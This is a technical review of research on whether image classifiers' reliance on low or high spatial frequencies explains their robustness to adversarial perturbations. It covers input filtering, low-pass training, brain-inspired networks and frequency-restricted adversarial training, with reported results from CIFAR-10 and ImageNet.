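Networks with components modelled on animal vision rely on a somewhat different range of frequencies. In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) tested four such designs and found that they used a mixture of low and middle frequencies. The researchers argue that this mixture avoids the losses on fog and contrast that adversarial training causes. Results from a network with feedback connections support the claim, with accuracy of 89.5% on fog and 90.1% on reduced contrast, compared with 80.1% and 59.9% for its ordinary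 counterpart. But two of the four designs did worse than their ordinary counterparts on both corruptions. All four resisted only very small adversarial perturbations, and at limits of 4/255 and 8/255 they did worse than adversarially trained networks.

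## Whether steering a network toward low frequencies makes it robust

If classifiers are fragile because they rely on fine detail, a classifier that cannot use fine detail should be hard to fool. Researchers have tested this by filtering the input images, altering the training images, and reweighting frequencies inside the network. Some of these changes force an attacker to use a larger perturbation. But on CIFAR-10, networks steered toward low frequencies without adversarial training still misclassify almost every image when attacked with perturbations of the usual maximum size.

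### Filtering the input

The easiest defence to apply is to filter the input and leave the network unchanged. JPEG compression seems suited to this because it rounds an image's DCT coefficients, the high-frequency ones most coarsely. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often restored the correct answer after a small fast gradient sign perturbation, but failed as the perturbation grew. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reported that compression helped on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs, especially against DeepFool.

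The DeepFool result is weak evidence about frequency because the steepest fall in the attack's success came at the highest JPEG quality setting, which removes almost no high-frequency content. DeepFool stops as soon as the network's answer changes, so its images lie just past a decision boundary, and almost any small disturbance can push them back. Maiya and colleagues add that the success of blurring cannot show that attacks are a high-frequency phenomenon. The matching test would remove the low frequencies, but that would also remove much of the evidence for the correct class.

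In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested several transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG compression and rebuilding a picture from patches of unperturbed photographs. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker knew the network but not the transformation. They attributed its strength partly to the transformations having no usable gradient for an attacker to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then reduced the strongest of these defences to 0% accuracy with attacks that accounted for the transformation.

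A plain low-pass filter does not even hide the gradient. Suppose a linear classifier has the score w · x, and a filter P in front of it keeps only the low frequencies. The score becomes w · Px, which equals Pw · x, so the attacker now faces a classifier with the weights Pw. By the formula for linear classifiers, its margin is

|w · Px| / ‖Pw‖.

A low-pass filter blocks attacks in the high frequencies it removes but leaves every weakness in the low frequencies it keeps. It helps a lot only if most of the classifier's weight was in the high frequencies. Ordinary ImageNet networks have their smallest margins at low frequencies, so the filter removes the part of the spectrum that an attacker needs least.

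Image-transformation defences can be vulnerable to low-frequency attacks. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) compared two versions of an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. The version using unrestricted random noise consistently failed to find an imperceptible perturbation against these defences, while the version using low-frequency noise usually succeeded.

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked the four best defences from a 2017 ImageNet competition. Each defence placed a preprocessing step, such as smoothing or a trained noise remover, in front of a group of networks that included an adversarially trained one. Low-frequency perturbations fooled these defences about as often as they fooled undefended networks. Perturbations restricted to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies did worse, so the smaller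 search space does not explain the result. Restricting the attack to low frequencies did not make it more effective against undefended networks. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences' earlier success had depended largely on attacks being high-frequency.

Their attack limit was 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, and the low-frequency perturbations were visible at that size. Their main low-frequency range also extended to about 64 cycles along each side of the image, well into what other researchers call middle frequencies. The result did not hold on CIFAR-10, where restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it against an adversarially trained network.

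### Training on low-passed images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that low-pass training gives CIFAR-10 networks large margins at high frequencies, but they did not test whether such networks resist an unrestricted attack. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* tested this with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies. The researchers compared it with a standard network and an adversarially trained one, on filtered test images and under a 20-step PGD attack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

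| Training | Lowest 4 × 4 kept | 8 × 8 | 12 × 12 | 16 × 16 | Full images | Full images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.6% | 17.9% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Low-passed images | 18.4% | 45.3% | 84.9% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 29.7% | 57.8% | 73.3% | 78.6% | 82.0% | 51.7% |

The network trained on low-passed images has almost the same accuracy with or without the high frequencies, as its designers intended. It is also ten percentage points more accurate on unperturbed images than the adversarially trained network. But under PGD attack, it correctly classifies only about five in 10,000 images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, low-pass training gave 0.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 27.8% and 23.3% for adversarial training.

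Perturbations against a network trained on low-pass-filtered CIFAR-10 images shifted to the frequencies the network still used, and were concentrated inside the square of frequencies that the filter had kept.

The waves' faintness can explain why that square contained so many targets for an attack. Suppose again that pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 and power falls as 1/f². In a CIFAR-10 photograph, waves of eight cycles would then have a typical l2 norm of about 0.25 per colour channel, whereas an attack with a limit of 8/255 can reach 1.0 per channel. By this rough estimate, only waves of fewer than about two cycles have a larger norm than the attack can reach. Cutting the spectrum at eight cycles removes the faintest waves but leaves many that the attacker can still reverse.

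CIFAR-10 should have been the most favourable dataset for this approach, because the high-frequency part of PGD perturbations against standard networks did more damage there than an equally wide low-frequency part. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the low-frequency part did more damage. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, which is further evidence that image size does not explain CIFAR-10's unusual behaviour.

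The two networks that favour low frequencies also differ on the left side of the table. The adversarially trained network is more accurate on the most heavily filtered images, which are little more than blurred outlines, although its training included no filtered images. The researchers infer that adversarial training teaches a network to extract more information, mostly about shape, from the lowest frequencies.

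A simpler reading is that adversarial training makes a network's answers less likely to change under perturbations in general, including heavy ones such as filtering. The results at 12 × 12 fit this reading better. The low-pass-trained network leads there by almost 12 points, so it has clearly learned to extract more class information from coarse images that resemble its training data. Training a standard network on 8 × 8 images would show how much class information they hold and whether the adversarially trained network's 57.8% is unusual.

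### Networks trained to resemble the visual cortex

The best evidence that a low-frequency bias improves robustness comes from neuroscience. Networks become somewhat more robust when researchers train them both to classify images and to imitate recordings from animals' visual cortex. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that these networks inherit from the brain a preference for low frequencies that helps protect them.

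They studied two such networks, both trained on greyscale images. The first learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, with an extra penalty that pushed it to treat two images as similar when a mouse's primary visual cortex responded to them similarly. The second learned to classify Tiny ImageNet images while also predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex.

For each test image, they picked a wrong class at random, ran PGD and a second gradient-based attack from several starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation that made the network predict that class. The table gives the average size of these perturbations and their half-power frequency, converted to cycles per image.

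| Network | Smallest perturbation, l-infinity | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10, mouse data | 3.09/255 | 10.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 20.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, monkey data | 2.64/255 | 19.6 |

Using the mouse data more than doubled the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network, but this gain is small by the standards of adversarial training. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about three standard deviations above the new average perturbation size, so an attack at that limit would succeed on nearly every image. Li and colleagues required the attack to produce a particular wrong answer, and an attacker who accepts any wrong answer would need even smaller perturbations.

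The monkey data are a problem for the hypothesis because they increased the perturbation size by 37% while the half-power frequency hardly moved. A second measure did show a modest shift. Li and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another and found the dividing frequency at which a network was equally likely to choose either photograph's class. A lower dividing frequency means that the network needs less of the spectrum to recognize the coarse image. It fell from 13.6 to 12.0 cycles with the monkey data and from 8.4 to 5.9 with the mouse data.

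Li and colleagues suggest that monkey cortex also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. Under these recording conditions, mouse neurons prefer patterns of about three cycles per image, and monkey neurons prefer about 16.

To test the hypothesis without brain data, they put a fixed blur in front of an 18-layer network and trained it on CIFAR-10. They report that the blur protected against attacks and common corruptions. The blur halves the amplitude of a four-cycle wave and leaves 6% of an eight-cycle wave, so it is stronger than the 16 × 16 filter in the previous experiment. It also stays in place during the attack, so it weakens the perturbation itself. The two results are compatible because the smallest successful perturbation can double and still be far below 8/255.

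Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower half-power frequencies needed larger perturbations to fool them. But seven of them were adversarially trained, and adversarial training changes both quantities, so the correlation cannot show that one causes the other. On ImageNet, frequency preference predicted less reliably how well networks handled corrupted images. On both datasets, too much blur also lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Li and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better principle than a preference for low frequencies.

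### A strong correlation and a failed intervention

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated correlation from cause more directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with seven 18-layer networks from earlier work, each trained to match human brain scans from one of seven successive regions of the visual system. Networks matched to later regions were more robust. They also used four controls: an ordinary network, one matched to random signals, and two matched to scans paired with the wrong pictures.

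For each network, they measured frequency reliance as the share of power that successful PGD perturbations had in each band. They then ranked the networks twice, once by the change in that share relative to the ordinary network and once by the gain in robustness. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Band, cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
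|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Subramanian and colleagues found that people use the band from 28 to 56 cycles to recognize objects. The correlation of 0.98 with that band fits the idea that brain-like training makes networks robust by teaching them to use the same frequencies as people. But the comparison covers only ten networks, and the bands are not independent. Each network's shares add up to one, so a fall in the highest band's share must raise the share of at least one other band.

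#### Scrambling the phase

To find out whether reliance on a band causes robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour chosen bands. They did this by phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of every wave but moves the crests of waves outside the chosen band to random positions. A wave with amplitude A and phase φ keeps its amplitude and gets the new phase

φ′ = angle of [ M · exp(iφ) + (1 − M) · exp(iφᵣ) ],

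where φᵣ is a random phase and M is a mask that is 1 in the protected band and 0 far outside it. Where M is 1 the phase is unchanged, and where M is 0 it is completely random. At M = 0.5 the new phase lies halfway between the old and the random one, so it moves by at most 90 degrees.

Phase determines where edges appear, so scrambling it outside the protected band turns the rest of the spectrum into a texture without recognizable shapes, while the protected band still shows the object. Scrambling more strongly discourages a network from using the other bands than filtering does, because a filter only removes the evidence in them, whereas scrambling leaves waves of full strength that no longer line up with the object.

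Shao and colleagues scrambled either 30% or 50% of the training images and tested only on unscrambled ones. They used 50 ImageNet classes, trained five networks from scratch for each condition, and measured accuracy under PGD at seven l-infinity limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

Networks trained to favour the 28–56 cycle band were less robust than ordinary ones, and scrambling more images reduced their robustness further. Their perturbations had more power in that band than before, so the training had worked as intended. Favouring low frequencies left robustness unchanged or slightly improved it. Networks trained to favour both bands, which is closer to the pattern in the brain-trained networks, were also less robust than ordinary ones.

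The next experiment reversed the mask and scrambled only one band. Scrambling the human band (28–56 cycles) reduced robustness, but scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more, so the human band is not especially important to a network's robustness.

If faint waves are fragile, this harm is expected, since a photograph's waves at 40 cycles have only about a fortieth of the amplitude of its one-cycle waves. In the brain-trained networks, this band's share rose, while the share of the highest band, which is even fainter, fell. The correlation may therefore partly reflect a move away from the faintest waves.

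The low-frequency result agrees with Li and colleagues on the direction of the effect but not on its size. For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues trained other networks with nearly the same recipe as the brain-trained ones, starting from pretrained weights. One learned to favour frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Its reliance shifted about twice as far as that of the brain-trained networks, yet it was no more robust than any of those seven. Another, trained with a mixture of low-pass masks, shifted up to four times as far but only matched one of the better brain-trained networks. If low-frequency reliance were the main cause of the brain-trained networks' robustness, the networks with much larger shifts should have been much more robust.

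Shao and colleagues also compared how the networks and the brain represented the similarity of 1,000 photographs. The frequency-trained networks were hardly more brain-like than ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations.

#### Limits of the method

Phase scrambling leaves the strength of every wave intact, and those strengths carry some class information. A zebra's stripes, for example, add power at certain frequencies no matter where their crests lie. The networks could therefore still learn texture cues from the bands that scrambling was meant to make useless. They could also use the full spectrum of the 50% to 70% of training images that the researchers left unscrambled.

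A weakness of the training for both bands together is that each scrambled image kept only the low frequencies or only the human band, so the networks were not trained to combine the two when the rest of the spectrum was unreliable.

One of the low-pass masks copied the blur that Li and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. A blur defined in pixels is much milder on a larger image. This one halves the amplitude of waves with 4 cycles across a 32-pixel image, but on a 224-pixel image it reaches that reduction only at 28 cycles. This condition is therefore a poor replication of the CIFAR-10 experiment, although another mask, which protected only frequencies below 3.5 cycles, was much stricter.

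When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary filtering instead of scrambling, the networks' reliance on particular frequencies shifted less precisely and none became more robust, which is consistent with the failure of low-pass training on CIFAR-10. They also note that a fixed blur layer, unlike altered training images, changes the gradients that an attack follows, which makes the gains reported by Li and colleagues harder to interpret. But blurring is linear and has an exact gradient, so it hides much less gradient information than the rounding in JPEG does.

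Brains may prefer certain spatial frequencies because of how their neurons are structured rather than because of the images they see. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that building such a preference into a network's design might have a different effect from training the network on altered images.

### Adversarial training within chosen bands

Maiya and colleagues kept the images intact and restricted the frequencies of the attacks used in adversarial training. For each of four frequency bands, they trained one network against perturbations in that band. They then trained 64 networks per dataset, each against perturbations at a single frequency. They attacked every network at every frequency.

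Networks resisted attacks best at the frequencies used in their training. Those trained on middle or high frequencies withstood attacks over a fairly wide range, and those trained on low frequencies over a narrower one. Leakage between frequencies may account for some of that breadth, because the attacks used l-infinity limits and taking the sign of a fine wave can create coarser ones. For example, taking the sign of a wave with 12 cycles across 32 pixels gives a pattern with 15% of its power at four cycles.

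Adversarial training in a frequency band has nearly the opposite purpose to steering a network toward that band. It trains the network to withstand changes there, which tends to make it *less* sensitive to those frequencies. So although training with low-frequency perturbations makes ImageNet networks more robust, this isn't evidence that they need to rely more on low frequencies. They already rely on low frequencies, and the training makes them more robust in the band where they are most vulnerable.

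This explains why, in the mixing experiment with λ, extra weight on low frequencies generally helped on ImageNet but eventually hurt on CIFAR-10. In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues used all four bands but weighted the most favoured band four times as heavily as the least favoured. Networks trained mainly on low-frequency perturbations behaved most like networks given ordinary adversarial training. Networks trained mainly on high-frequency perturbations were more accurate on unperturbed images, except on CIFAR-10.

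On ImageNet, adversarial training is easier for the network when the attacker uses most of the perturbation budget on high frequencies. The network relied little on those frequencies, so it keeps more of its accuracy on unperturbed images. Normally trained networks do use high frequencies on CIFAR-10, so the same training lowers their accuracy more.

Maiya and colleagues found that training a network on low-frequency perturbations protected it against those frequencies in their experiments. They present this as a correction to Yin and colleagues, who they say had claimed that such training does not help. But the "fog noise" network of Yin and colleagues also became more robust to single low-frequency waves, even though it did worse on fog itself. So both groups found that a network can learn to resist low-frequency perturbations of the kind it trained on.

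### Reweighting frequencies inside robust networks

If low-frequency bias is not enough by itself, it might still improve a network that also receives adversarial training. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* tests this with a small module placed inside the network. A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of grids, called feature maps, which record where each learned pattern occurs. The module splits each map x into a low-pass part x_L and the remainder, and outputs

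α · x_L + (1 − α) · (x − x_L),

where the network learns α for each map within the range from 0.5 to 1. The network can therefore favour the low frequencies of its feature maps but not the high ones. Filtering feature maps instead of images avoids discarding fine detail at the start, which had cost earlier methods four to five points of accuracy on unperturbed images.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, instead propose steering networks toward high frequencies. They argue that adversarial training makes networks underuse helpful fine detail, and that recovering it would improve them. Their module, placed after the first convolutional layer, separates the high-frequency part of the feature maps, passes it through three extra layers that learn to correct it, and adds the result back. An extra penalty keeps the network's attention to high frequencies near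 a set level.

Both groups tested their modules on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255, using the same 34-layer network design. The table covers three versions of adversarial training. TRADES also penalizes differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked images, and AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

| Adversarial training | Favouring low frequencies | Restoring high frequencies |
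|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.43% → 51.87% | 51.69% → 53.76% |
| TRADES | 52.30% → 52.88% | 53.40% → 53.86% |
| AWP | 53.90% → 55.18% | 53.90% → 54.64% |

A module that steers a network toward low frequencies and one with the opposite aim both raise accuracy under a strong attack, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the second module, which is theirs, clearly outperforms the low-frequency one. This is true for ordinary PGD training, but the low-frequency module does better in the published AWP results. The two papers' TRADES baselines also differ by 1.1 points, which is more than either module added to TRADES.

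The researchers' own control experiments suggest that much of the low-frequency module's benefit has little to do with frequency. They fixed α instead of letting an 18-layer network learn it. At α = 0.5, the module multiplies every feature map by 0.5, so it favours no frequency. That version reached 53.91% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 54.75% for learned weights. The baseline appears to be the plain TRADES network, which scored 52.53%, so more than half of the gain came without any frequency preference. Even α = 0.1, which strongly favours high frequencies, gave 53.19%. Favouring low frequencies beat favouring high ones by only about a point.

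That gain also shrank under a stronger attack. With the same 18-layer network and TRADES, the module added 2.2 points against 20-step PGD but only 0.4 against AutoAttack, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. Most of its other gains held up better. The largest network tested with the module reached 57.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.61% for a rival method that learns which attacks to train on.

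The high-frequency module did better on harder datasets. Combined with AWP, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.9% to 31.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 57.1% to 60.7% on ten easily classified ImageNet classes. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose slightly in both cases. To check whether the module merely hides the gradient, Zhang and colleagues also tested it on perturbations made against other networks, since these do not depend on the defended network's gradient. The module improved accuracy in every test, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, so at least part of the gain appears to be real.

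Part of that gain may come from the extra layers. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the correction layers raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 47.8%, and the penalty that specifically counteracts low-frequency bias added another 0.5 points. The vision transformer that Huang, Chen and Lin trained on 50 million synthetic images reached 72.0% under the same attack limit, without a module that favours any frequency band.

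## Whether frequency identifies which individual features are fragile

Making a whole network rely more on low frequencies does little for its robustness, but the frequency of an individual feature might still indicate how fragile that feature is. The experiments described so far compare frequency bands of the image or whole networks, whereas the definition of a non-robust feature applies to individual functions. No published study appears to have compared the spatial frequency of each learned feature in a deep network with how easily an attack reverses it. The measurement is feasible, and several studies come close to it.

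### The spectrum of a learned feature

The Fourier transform of a feature's gradient with respect to the image gives the feature's sensitivity to each wave. We use the gradient because a feature deep inside a network is a nonlinear function of the image and has no single filter whose frequency we could measure. Krishnamachari and colleagues applied this method to a network's loss, but their proof covers any differentiable function that outputs one number, including a feature.

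Let g be the gradient of a feature f at some image, and ĝ its Fourier transform. The feature's mean frequency is then

m(f) = E[ Σ r(u, v) · |ĝ(u, v)|² / Σ |ĝ(u, v)|² ],

where r(u, v) is the frequency of each wave in cycles per image, the sums run over all waves, and E averages over images. Adding up the power of the three colour channels, rather than averaging the channels first, keeps opposite effects of red and green from cancelling. The average over images can still mislead. A unit that responds to fur in one photograph and to an outline in another gets a mean frequency that describes neither.

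For the robustness of the same feature, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, offer a suitable formula. They devised it for whole layers, and for a single feature it becomes

R(f) = E[ max |f(x′) − f(x)| ] / E|f(x₁) − f(x₂)|,

where x′ ranges over the permitted perturbations of x, and x₁ and x₂ are two random images. If R is 1, an attacker can move the feature as far as it typically differs between two photographs. The formula ignores the class label, so a full test would also measure the feature's worst-case usefulness.

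Under a small l2 attack, the numerator of this fraction is about ε times the length of the gradient. The mean frequency depends only on how the gradient's power is divided among the waves, not on the gradient's length. Any link between the two quantities must therefore come from the photographs, not from how the quantities are defined.

For linear features the link is exact if the strengths of different waves are uncorrelated. Goh's penalty, the amount of usefulness that an l2 attack removes, then becomes

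penalty = ε / √(Σ sₖ · τₖ),

where sₖ is the share of the gradient's power on wave k and τₖ is the variance of the photographs along that wave. A feature on faint waves has a small sum and a large penalty.

Even here the mean frequency is a crude summary. Suppose that τ falls as 1/f². A feature that uses only an eight-cycle wave and one that divides its power equally between waves of one and 15 cycles both have a mean frequency of 8. In units of the penalty for a one-cycle wave, the penalty is 8 for the first feature and 1.4 for the second, because the strong one-cycle wave accounts for nearly all of the second feature's variation.

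### What a good proxy must do

Frequency would be a good stand-in for fragility if it met four conditions:

- **Ranking within one network.** Of two features in the same network, the one with the higher frequency should usually be easier to reverse.
- **Little spread within a band.** Features with similar frequencies should have similar robustness, or the band says little about any one of them.
- **Information beyond signal strength.** Among features of equal strength, frequency should still predict fragility. Otherwise it only stands in for strength, which researchers can measure directly.
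- **Stability across datasets.** The relation should hold on ImageNet and SVHN as well as on CIFAR-10.

The stability condition looks doubtful because the frequency bands in which ordinary networks are most fragile differ between datasets. But this evidence is about whole networks, and testing the other three conditions requires evidence about individual features.

### A robust feature made of fine detail

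Extending the toy calculation from a single wave coefficient to many shows that high frequency does not imply fragility. *The numbers are again invented.* Suppose an image has 400 independent high-frequency coefficients, each like the faint one in that calculation, with separation μ = 0.5 and noise σ = 0.25. An l2 attack of size 1 can reverse any one of them.

Dividing the sum of the 400 features by 20 gives a combined feature whose direction has unit length. Its separation is 400 × 0.5 / 20 = 10, while its noise stays at 0.25. An attacker with a budget of 1 can shift it by at most 1, which leaves a separation of 9, or 36 standard deviations. The combined feature is almost perfectly accurate with or without the attack, although it contains only fine detail and each of its parts is fragile.

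The same attack defeats a low-frequency feature with a separation of 0.5, such as a slight tint over the whole picture. With noise of 0.25, the feature's accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3%, exactly as it does for a single fine coefficient, so frequency alone does not determine whether a feature is fragile.

The penalty formula for uncorrelated waves also fails for the pooled feature. Each coefficient has a typical size of 0.56, so the formula predicts a penalty of 1.8. The true penalty is 0.1, because the 400 coefficients all vary with the label and their sum has a typical size of 10. A power spectrum shows how strong each wave is but not whether the waves are correlated.

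Photographs probably contain few features like this one. Under the assumptions used earlier for CIFAR-10 photographs, a single coefficient at 15 cycles has a typical size of about 0.09. If the class shifts each coefficient by a tenth of that, it would take nearly 3,000 of them to reach a separation of even 0.5, the common l2 limit, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 across all frequencies. The coefficients would also need the same sign in every image of a class, but a zebra's stripes, for example, shift from one picture to the next. The example shows that frequency can't define fragility, but frequency could still work well as a rule of thumb for small photographs.

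### Linear features of trucks and frogs

Goh's plot of truck and frog features comes closest to a feature-by-feature comparison. The high-frequency features were less useful and less robust, which meets the ranking condition for one pair of CIFAR-10 classes. But the features are the singular vectors of the data, which are the independent directions along which the images vary, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Under an l2 attack, the robustness of such a feature equals its singular value, which is its signal strength. The plot therefore cannot show that frequency helps predict robustness once signal strength is known.

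Goh also describes making a useful, non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, rather than by pooling many weak features. This kind of mixture can mislead any frequency measure. Suppose a feature puts a weight of 0.05 on the strong coefficient from the earlier toy calculation (μ = 10, σ = 10) and a weight of almost 1 on a faint high-frequency coefficient of typical size 0.1 that is unrelated to the class. Its usefulness is 0.70, and an attack of size 1 reduces that to −0.70. Over 99% of its gradient power is at the high frequency, but all of its class information is in the strong coefficient. A researcher who looked only at the spectrum would wrongly conclude that the network had found a predictive pattern in the fine detail.

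Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the main explanation. They perturbed each image toward the next class, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the results. If the attack had targeted mixed features, it would have changed only their useless part. The new network would then have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary test images, but it classified 43.7% of them correctly.

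In the same exchange, two researchers commented that non-robust features are a special case of a familiar problem, in which networks depend on superficial correlations that fail when conditions change. Their example was the ImageNet network that reaches 50% accuracy on high-passed images nearly invisible to people. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example as further evidence that networks use predictive patterns that mean nothing to people. They also agreed that small bounded perturbations are only a fraction of the changes a network should withstand, but defended their focus on features that people cannot perceive.

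The high-pass result shows that fine detail can be both useful and invisible, but it does not show that a small attack can reverse that detail. Invisible detail is usually faint, so it is probably fragile, though the experiment did not attack the network trained on it.

### Frequencies that help one image and hurt another

Chen, Ren and Yan, in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), go below the level of bands and score every frequency in every image. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The members here are the image's wave coefficients, and the winnings are the network's output for the correct class. The score of coefficient i is

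φᵢ = average over random orders of [ V(coefficients before i, and i) − V(coefficients before i) ],

where V is the output when the image contains only the listed coefficients, minus the output when it contains none. The mean brightness always stays in. A positive score means that the coefficient tends to push the network toward the right answer, and a negative score means the opposite.

The scores differed greatly between images. For a photograph of a goldfish, most of the helpful coefficients were at low frequencies, and those at middle and high frequencies were mostly harmful. For a shark, the helpful coefficients were mainly high-frequency ones that traced its contour. On CIFAR-10, at least a tenth of the coefficients at every frequency had clearly positive scores, and at least a tenth had clearly negative ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that a coefficient's contribution does not necessarily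 depend on its frequency. This is evidence against the condition that features within a band differ little, although the scores measure contribution and not fragility.

Average scores still varied with frequency. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, low frequencies had clearly positive average scores on unperturbed images, while high frequencies had average scores near zero. Under attack, the high-frequency average became clearly negative. Large positive and negative scores can cancel, so a network may use fine detail even when the high-frequency average is near zero.

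Chen and colleagues then split finished PGD perturbations into parts. The part that changed helpful coefficients caused nearly as many errors as the whole perturbation, and far more than the part that changed harmful ones. The high-frequency part also caused more errors than the low-frequency part, but some of that difference is due to the high band containing more coefficients.

They also report that high frequencies had larger scores, positive or negative, in classes such as bird, cat and deer than in classes such as car and truck. Classes with larger high-frequency scores in the ordinary network, whether positive or negative, had lower accuracy under attack after adversarial training, with a correlation of −0.88. The correlation is based on only ten classes, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to −0.97. Classes that differ only in fine detail may also be harder to defend for other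 reasons, such as their similarity to one another.

Chen and colleagues compared selection by score with selection by frequency in a training experiment. They took the harmful coefficients from some images of a class, added them to other images of that class, and trained adversarially on the result. With an 18-layer network and TRADES on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.9% to 48.9%. Suppressing high frequencies instead lowered it to 45.5%. The methods also differ in that one adds content and the other removes it, but the result does not support frequency as the better guide.

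As with any results from filtered test images, the scores reflect both the evidence in a coefficient and the network's reaction to unfamiliar images. A learned feature usually draws on many coefficients, so a coefficient is not the same as a learned feature.

### Useful features in every band

Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024), looked for useful features in narrow bands of ImageNet photographs. They trained a separate small convolutional network from scratch on each band, and attacked both these networks and an ordinary one with PGD confined to the same band:

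| Band, cycles per image | Trained and tested on the band | The same network, attacked in the band | Ordinary network, attacked in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 58.6% | 0.3% | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 59.3% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | 59.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| 75–90 | 57.6% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 105–120 | 52.8% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

Every band supports more than 50% accuracy, compared with about 73% for the full spectrum. Most classes were also about equally easy to classify in all bands. Useful information is therefore spread over the whole spectrum, although the band from 75 to 90 cycles needs about eleven times as many coefficients as the lowest band to reach the same accuracy.

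Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-frequency features are more robust than high-frequency ones. They attacked an ordinary network and then filtered the attacked images. The network's predictions were fairly stable when only the lowest frequencies remained, but errors appeared as higher frequencies were restored. They argue that attacks at any frequency disturb the high-frequency features, which then override the stable low-frequency ones. High-frequency features also dominated in unattacked photographs of spiders. The network assigned several species to a single spider class at low frequencies, and its predictions became correct as higher frequencies were added.

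The filtered images did not test whether low-frequency features are robust, because a robust feature has to withstand the worst perturbation aimed at that feature. The attack targeted the network's answer to the full image, and the filter then removed part of the perturbation. When the attack targeted a network limited to frequencies up to 15 cycles, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 0.3%. The table suggests that the low-frequency features this network had learned were almost as fragile as those in any other band.

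The ordinary network was most robust to attacks in the lowest band, at 17.5%. That band also has the fewest waves for an attacker to use. If the network gave every wave equal weight, an l2 attack there would need to be more than three times as large as one between 75 and 90 cycles to have the same effect.

Attacks that used only frequencies above 15 cycles reduced the network trained on the lowest band to 0.0% accuracy. Its training images had contained nothing at those frequencies, so it could not have learned a useful feature there. The likely cause is that training never suppressed its response to those waves, though the sign step of the attack may also have leaked some power into the lowest band. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks trained on low-passed images had large margins at high frequencies. Fragility at a frequency is therefore weak evidence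 that a network has found predictive information there. Engstrom and colleagues likewise distinguish a network that is merely sensitive to a direction from one that relies on a feature that predicts the class.

### Faint detail made stronger

In *Revisiting Visual Model Robustness* (2023), Lin, Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis that networks are fragile because they rely on imperceptible high frequencies. They suspected that earlier studies disagreed because each set the boundary between low and high frequencies by hand, so they defined the low frequencies as the central part of the spectrum that holds 80% of an image's power.

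For each image, Lin and colleagues ranked all the waves by the size of the loss gradient. On CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the waves with the largest gradients were mostly high-frequency, which they interpret as consistent evidence of high sensitivity to high frequencies. On ImageNet, some low frequencies also had large gradients.

Their definition makes this outcome likely. The boundary falls about a fifth of the way from the centre of the spectrum to its limit, so more than nine in ten waves count as high. On ImageNet, these include most of what other researchers call middle frequencies. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Maiya and colleagues, who reported that ImageNet networks are most sensitive to low to middle frequencies.

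Lin and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to poor learning. They argue that high frequencies carry little information, the network fits them badly, and the badly fitted directions keep steep gradients. But they calculate "information" from each band's share of an image's power, which measures the band's strength, not how much information it contains about the class. The accuracies in the table above show that a weak band can contain a lot of information about the class.

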